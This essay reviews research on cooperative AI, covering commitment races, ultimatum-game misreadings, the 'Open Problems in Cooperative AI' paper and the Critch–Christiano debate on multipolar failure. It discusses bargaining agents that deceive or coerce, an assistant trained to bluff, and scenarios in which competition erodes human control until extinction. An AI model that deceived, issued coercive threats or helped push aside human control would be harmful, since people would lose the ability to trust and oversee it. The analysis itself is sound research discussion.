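Shah agreed in AN #94 that these were "pretty hard problems", but he preferred to describe them the way his Overcooked paper did, by saying that the best thing for an agent to do depends heavily on who its partner is, and that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if it is wrong about its partner. This description covers both of Clifton's problems without assuming that anyone plays optimally, so it also applies to people and badly trained systems.

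It leaves out some of what principals can do beforehand. In a discussion of Shah's draft, Clifton pointed out that principals could coordinate on how their agents would bargain, so that the agents would know enough about each other. Shah replied that principals who could coordinate fully would just build one agent. But principals can also coordinate partially. For example, two rival companies might agree on a procedure for emergencies while keeping everything else separate.

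In his description, Shah also says little about who benefits. If agent 2 knows for certain that agent 1 will drive on, it should yield and accept a payoff of −1. This avoids a crash, but it also rewards agent 1 for refusing to yield.

### Commitment races

That reward gives each agent a reason to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in a 2019 post, which Shah summarised in AN #63 without adding an opinion. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to yield, but if both do it at once, they crash. The pressure to be first also leaves agents less time to work out which commitments are wise.

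Two agents could even get into this trouble while trying to defend themselves. Suppose they have $10 to divide. One thinks an even split is fair and commits to refusing anything under $5. The other thinks it deserves $6 because it did more of the work, and commits to refusing anything less. Their minimum demands add up to $11, so they get nothing.

Clifton proposed a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. If both agents choose a split that gives each more than it would expect from playing Chicken, both should prefer the split. Clifton acknowledged that this fails if they use different rules to calculate the split, as the agents with the $10 did. He suggested committing to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single offer.

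Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, thought commitment races would happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. An agent that considers $5 fair could accept a demand for $6 slightly less than five-sixths of the time. The other agent would then average slightly less than $5, so it would gain nothing by demanding more. But if it demands $6 anyway, the deal fails slightly more than one time in six. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about ideally rational agents, but wasn't confident that the systems people build would be ideally rational. Yudkowsky also said he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem.

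The problem of commitment races was still unresolved in 2025. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that agents could resist pressure from one another by not simulating each other until they had committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands, like the extra dollar above, from escalating into disaster.

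Commitments could let AI systems cooperate on the condition that others do the same, but they could also lock in incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk has continued to study both possibilities in an agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain, such as surrogate goals, that leave no party worse off.

### Misreading the other side

Agents may also fail to reach a deal because they misunderstand why the other side behaves as it does. In 2021, AN #150 illustrated this with the ultimatum game. A Proposer offers to split $10 with a Responder, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. In this example, the Responder has shown over many rounds that it rejects any offer of less than $4.

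The Responder might be building a reputation so that people will offer it more in future. Or it might have committed to refusing unfair offers, perhaps because it dislikes them. Both explanations fit every round equally well, so watching more rounds won't tell us which is right. Suppose we then play against the Responder once, with no future rounds. If we think it was only protecting its reputation, we may offer $1 and try to keep $9. But if it had committed to refusing unfair offers, it will reject ours and we'll both get nothing.

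Even so, the Proposer would have to be fairly confident to make this mistake. It can keep $6 for certain by offering $4, so offering $1 has a higher expected value only if the Proposer is more than two-thirds sure that the Responder was building a reputation.

Clifton's original post, *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, has a more detailed model. A Responder may reject an unfair offer because it dislikes unfairness, because it expects better offers later, or both. Clifton compares two possible Responders. With the amount to be split scaled to $10, both accept anything above $2 when they expect to play again. In a one-off game, the Responder that mainly dislikes unfairness accepts anything above $1.50, while the one that mainly wants better offers later accepts anything above $0.50.

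If the Proposer is 90% sure it faces the second kind, offering just over $0.50 earns it about 0.9 × $9.50 = $8.55 on average, while offering just over $1.50 earns it about $8.50 for certain. It therefore makes the lower offer, which the first kind of Responder will reject. If it is only 50% sure, it makes the higher offer and gets a deal.

Clifton acknowledged that he had chosen the 90% figure to produce a bad result, and in this model the mistake requires a confidence of at least 89%. But he argued that no number of earlier rounds would correct the mistake. Developers would have to give the Proposer sensible beliefs to start with and make sure it considered every explanation that fit the evidence. The Responder may also be trying to hide the truth, because a reputation for refusing unfair offers is most useful if it looks like a firm commitment.

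AN #150 also covered a proposal by Clifton called collaborative game specification. Before bargaining, the agents talk and try to agree on a description of their game, including what each side wants and can do. They then play an equilibrium of that game, and can use the same conversation to decide which kind. In the ultimatum game, a Responder could explain that it will reject anything under $4 even though the two will never meet again, and the Proposer could then offer $4.

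A Responder that would accept $1 has an incentive to make the same claim. Clifton answered that an agent should refuse to continue if the other's description is too different from its own, since a large difference is some evidence of lying. A Proposer that expected the Responder to accept $1 might therefore walk away on hearing $4, even if the Responder was telling the truth. A more tolerant Proposer would reach more deals with honest Responders but would also pay more to liars.

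## How did it judge Cooperative AI as a research field?

Clifton's agenda was about how interactions between AI systems could go disastrously wrong. In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, proposed a broader field that would also cover everyday cooperation, such as merging in traffic or scheduling a meeting. It described the field as AI research that tries to help people and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare".

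The Alignment Newsletter covered the 2020 paper "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" in AN #133 in January 2021. Later that year, in AN #150, Shah gave his opinion of a shorter article by Allan Dafoe and others in the journal *Nature*. He liked the field's goals but was less sure about how to achieve them. Shah wasn't entirely an outsider, since he is thanked in the 2020 paper for his input.

### How it differs from alignment

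If a landlord and a tenant each have an AI assistant negotiate the rent, an alignment researcher would want each assistant to pursue what its own user wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, because the person's wishes take priority over the machine's. They place it largely outside Cooperative AI, which takes the parties' preferences as given. Their main interest is the "horizontal" problem of how the landlord and the tenant, whose wishes both count, can agree on a lease that each prefers to no lease.

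"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" described the field as a bet that researchers in areas such as game theory, machine translation and alignment would make more progress by talking to each other about cooperation. It also argued that machine learning had paid too much attention to zero-sum games like Go and poker. To check this, it sorted papers on multi-agent topics by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then compared which fields cited them. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

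The team calls the keywords a rough proxy, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference. Their evidence that pure conflict is rare in life is weaker. They point out that if two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the players have some common interest in the vast majority of them. But this counts every game once, however often people face it. They argue more convincingly that adding a third player to a conflict usually gives two of the players a reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

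### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate understanding with two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problems C and D. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

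Column does better with C whatever Row does. If Row knows this, both choose C and get 1. But if Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose either problem, C is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 to Row and D is worth 0.5. Row therefore chooses D, works alone and gets 0, even though the two never disagreed about anything.

An AI system could avoid such mistakes by learning what others want, but people often can't state their preferences fully and may have reasons to misstate them. More understanding can also make cooperation harder. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round. If both players see this, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and if they continue this reasoning back to the first round, they defect from the start.

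Sometimes two players understand each other's preferences but don't know what the other will do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 0, and one who hunts a stag alone gets −1.2. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either will hunt a hare, because hunting the stag is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1 on average. Communication easily solves this, because if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both want to follow through.

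Communication works less well when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, a driver who hears the other promise to drive straight can pretend not to have heard. One open problem is how to make communication trustworthy when each side could gain by deceiving the other. For some cases, the team suggests cryptography that allows a narrow use of private information while hiding the rest. For example, medical researchers could learn from many people's health records without seeing them.

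Commitments matter when communication isn't enough for cooperation. Suppose a self-driving car wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car would let it in, but only if it will keep moving and not stay in the lane. Both would benefit if the first car could commit to moving on. The team considered promises that depend on what others do especially useful, though harder to make. In their example, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same, so no state has to give up its own system alone. The team wanted AI researchers to develop languages for writing such commitments and ways to predict how others would respond to them.

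Institutions are the rules and customs that support the other three capabilities. On a file-sharing network, for instance, people may begin by refusing to send files to anyone who doesn't share. The designers can later build that rule into the software by slowing downloads for people who contribute nothing. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and let an AI system design it. They warn that such a design might perform better but be harder to understand. People may trust a simple voting system partly because they can see how it works, and they might reject a better one they can't follow.

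### Skills that also serve cartels and extortionists

All of these capabilities can be misused, as Dafoe and colleagues discuss at some length. People who cooperate well may harm everyone else. Criminals use reputation systems on the dark web to decide whom to trust, and bidders at an auction can agree to keep prices down. Some economists and lawyers worry that pricing algorithms could make firms more likely to collude, even if the firms never communicate.

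The same skills help with coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, one that can sound honest can deceive, and one that can make credible promises can make credible threats. It may be hard to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to coerce, because cooperation often relies on coercion. A contract, for example, works partly because each side accepts that it will pay a penalty for breaking it.

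Even so, the team's working hypothesis is that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They give three reasons. By definition, cooperation benefits the people who cooperate, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect that may often be smaller. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and end up about as evenly matched as before. Evolution and history have tended to favour larger cooperative groups, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states.

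The argument about cancelling out is the most doubtful. Dafoe and colleagues illustrated it with nuclear deterrence, but a few decades without nuclear war aren't enough to show that deterrence is safe. Commitment races are a clear counterexample, since two drivers in a game of chicken are more likely to crash if both become better at binding themselves. The historical argument also has a gap, since a large state may outcompete small tribes without making its own people better off. They presented the hypothesis as something to investigate and admitted that much depends on who gains the skills.

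They also asked whether researchers could favour skills more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Unenforced communication might be one, because an agent can ignore messages that don't help it. A contract that needs everyone's consent might be safer than a device that lets one agent bind itself alone. Such contracts would address commitment races directly, but only if the agents had no other way to bind themselves.

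### How Shah thought the field could reduce x-risk

The *Nature* article made the case to a wider audience. Turner quoted its abstract to fellow readers in *Alignment reading group*. According to the abstract, diverse AI systems will soon interact with each other and with people on roads, in markets and on social media, and autonomous vehicles that engage badly with people would fail to deliver their benefits and might even disrupt stable human relationships.

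According to Shah's summary in AN #150, the article's authors wanted researchers to shift effort from autonomous systems that learn in isolation to systems that promote mutually beneficial action. They considered three kinds of cooperation: between AI systems, as in Hanabi or the negotiation game Diplomacy; between an AI system and people, as in an assistance game; and between people with help from AI, such as machine translation.

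Shah's opinion gave a way in which each kind of cooperation could reduce existential risk:

- AI systems that cooperate well with any kind of agent should be less likely to end up in conflicts, failed bargains or commitment races.
- Systems that cooperate well with people in particular should be easier to align with their principals, and should get on better with everyone else.
- Systems that help others cooperate could make it easier to deal with global problems such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

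He thought all three would make the world better in expectation if researchers achieved them. He felt best about helping others cooperate because it seemed to offer the most room for improvement. He also thought it almost included the other two, since an AI system that negotiates for someone improves cooperation by taking part, presumably negotiating better than that person would have.

This response is warmer than the one he gave to Clifton's agenda in AN #86, where he thought the work was valuable mainly to people who care overwhelmingly about s-risks. The two opinions are compatible, because someone who doesn't worry much about threats between AI systems can still want governments to prepare better for a pandemic. Dafoe and colleagues use this example in the 2020 paper, pointing out that to prepare, countries have to agree on who pays, report outbreaks honestly and keep their promises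 to share supplies even when a crisis tempts them not to.

But a problem with a lot of room for improvement can still be hard to improve. Countries have long understood the benefits of sharing supplies, and better translation or advice won't remove a government's temptation to keep vaccines for its own voters. Shah's opinion includes no estimate of how much AI research could change this.

AN #150 refers readers to AN #52 for some arguments against his view that these goals would make the world better. The dangers described in the 2020 paper are a serious objection to the option he liked best, because an AI system that helps any group cooperate will help a cartel as readily as a health agency unless its developers find a way to distinguish between such groups.

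*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the paper's page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Dafoe worked when he wrote the paper. Shah mentioned the foundation in AN #150 as a new nonprofit supporting research on these topics.

### Learning to cooperate in games or from text

The *Nature* article recommended getting AI systems to cooperate with each other through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Shah called this "plausible but not obvious" in AN #150. He could imagine that pretraining a large language model and then finetuning it to be cooperative using human judgements would be better. Of all the work in the field, he was most excited about finding out which research bets were best.

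His alternative, an example of the hybrid approach that AN #169 later mentioned, is much closer to how developers build general-purpose agents today. They finetune models using judgements of the models' answers from people and, increasingly, from other AI models, and they usually add reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. Few start with untrained agents and leave them to develop social skills in a simulated world.

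Pretraining has also largely solved one of the field's open problems. Dafoe and colleagues thought the greatest challenge in communication might be giving people and machines enough shared background knowledge to understand each other. Agents that invented their own languages through MARL usually developed ones very unlike human language. Pretraining gives a language model human language, along with a good deal of knowledge about what people want and how they usually bargain.

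It is less clear that finetuning on human judgements produces cooperation between agents that serve different people. A judge who reads one answer can tell whether it is polite and helpful to the user, but can't easily tell whether the same behaviour will lead to a good deal when thousands of copies of the agent meet agents from another company. For example, a judge could approve of every move that each of Clifton's turn-taking agents makes in training, and the agents would still crash when they met.

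Human judgements can also reward the wrong behaviour. A landlord who rates his assistant on how much rent it gets may train it to bluff. Finetuning therefore helps most with understanding and communication, and much less with commitment and institutions, which depend on what the other side can verify and enforce.

MARL could still be useful as a later stage of training, for pretrained models to practise with many different partners. Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play agent benefited from such variety in Overcooked. Shah was comparing starting points, and developments over the past five years have supported his view on that question. The remaining problem matters more as AI agents take on real responsibilities, and groups of them already trade assets worth millions of dollars.

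### Is it enough to align each system?

Shah approved of Cooperative AI, but this left open how important it was compared with alignment. Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher whose work the newsletter covered in AN #103, AN #118 and AN #146, thought that people worried about extinction were neglecting problems that involve many AI systems and many principals. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or system is the cause.

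Critch explained that some processes continue no matter who carries them out. Turner, in *AI alignment reading group*, quoted the post's abstract, where Critch gives wars and economies as relatively obvious examples and claims that at least a few such processes could threaten human existence as AI improves. For example, companies might compete by handing more decisions to AI systems. A company that keeps people in charge is slower, so it loses customers to a less cautious one. Replacing any one company or system changes little, because another soon does the same job. Critch concluded that more researchers who worry about existential risk should study these processes, and that multi-agent reinforcement learning was a promising place to start.

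Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that the world would be safer if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and that work on AI could help. But he thought Critch's stories would basically turn out fine if each AI system did what its principal wanted. In the stories, people adopt less well-aligned systems because those systems are more capable, and eventually they can't collect the profits of companies they nominally own. They wouldn't have to choose between alignment and capability if alignment were easier and worked better, so Christiano took the stories as a reason to work on alignment.

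Critch answered that he didn't see cooperation as a substitute for alignment. He wrote that "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. He expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to give their own stakeholders an advantage, which is a much lower standard than the reliability needed for people to keep control. Competition could then push companies towards less and less human control, even if each system served its owner well for a while.

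Christiano and Critch disagreed most about the need for new technical research. Christiano expected reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people do, so he thought improving coordination between existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than working on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Critch suspected that Christiano was underestimating technical ideas. He pointed to smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, as a technical invention that had already changed how some people cooperate.

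Critch and Christiano did not persuade each other about how much improvements in alignment would change what companies release. They agreed to leave the question open, partly because much of the relevant information about companies' plans was confidential. Christiano also published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier, and noted that it was similar to Critch's story in many ways. He meant it as a picture of what might happen if alignment turned out to be hard. The two largely agreed on how a disaster might unfold, but they recommended different research because they disagreed about which part would be easiest to change.

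Christiano's position was close to Shah's in AN #150. Both thought better cooperation would help with many of the world's problems, but doubted that MARL was the best way to get it. Unlike Shah, Christiano added that people who cooperate better also develop technology faster, so they reach future dangers sooner. He thought improving cooperation offered a better trade-off between these effects than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making people's and institutions' beliefs more accurate. Critch agreed with that ranking but cautioned that some accurate beliefs could make cooperation harder. For instance, if everyone comes to expect betrayal, the expectation can be self-fulfilling because it gives everyone a reason to betray first.
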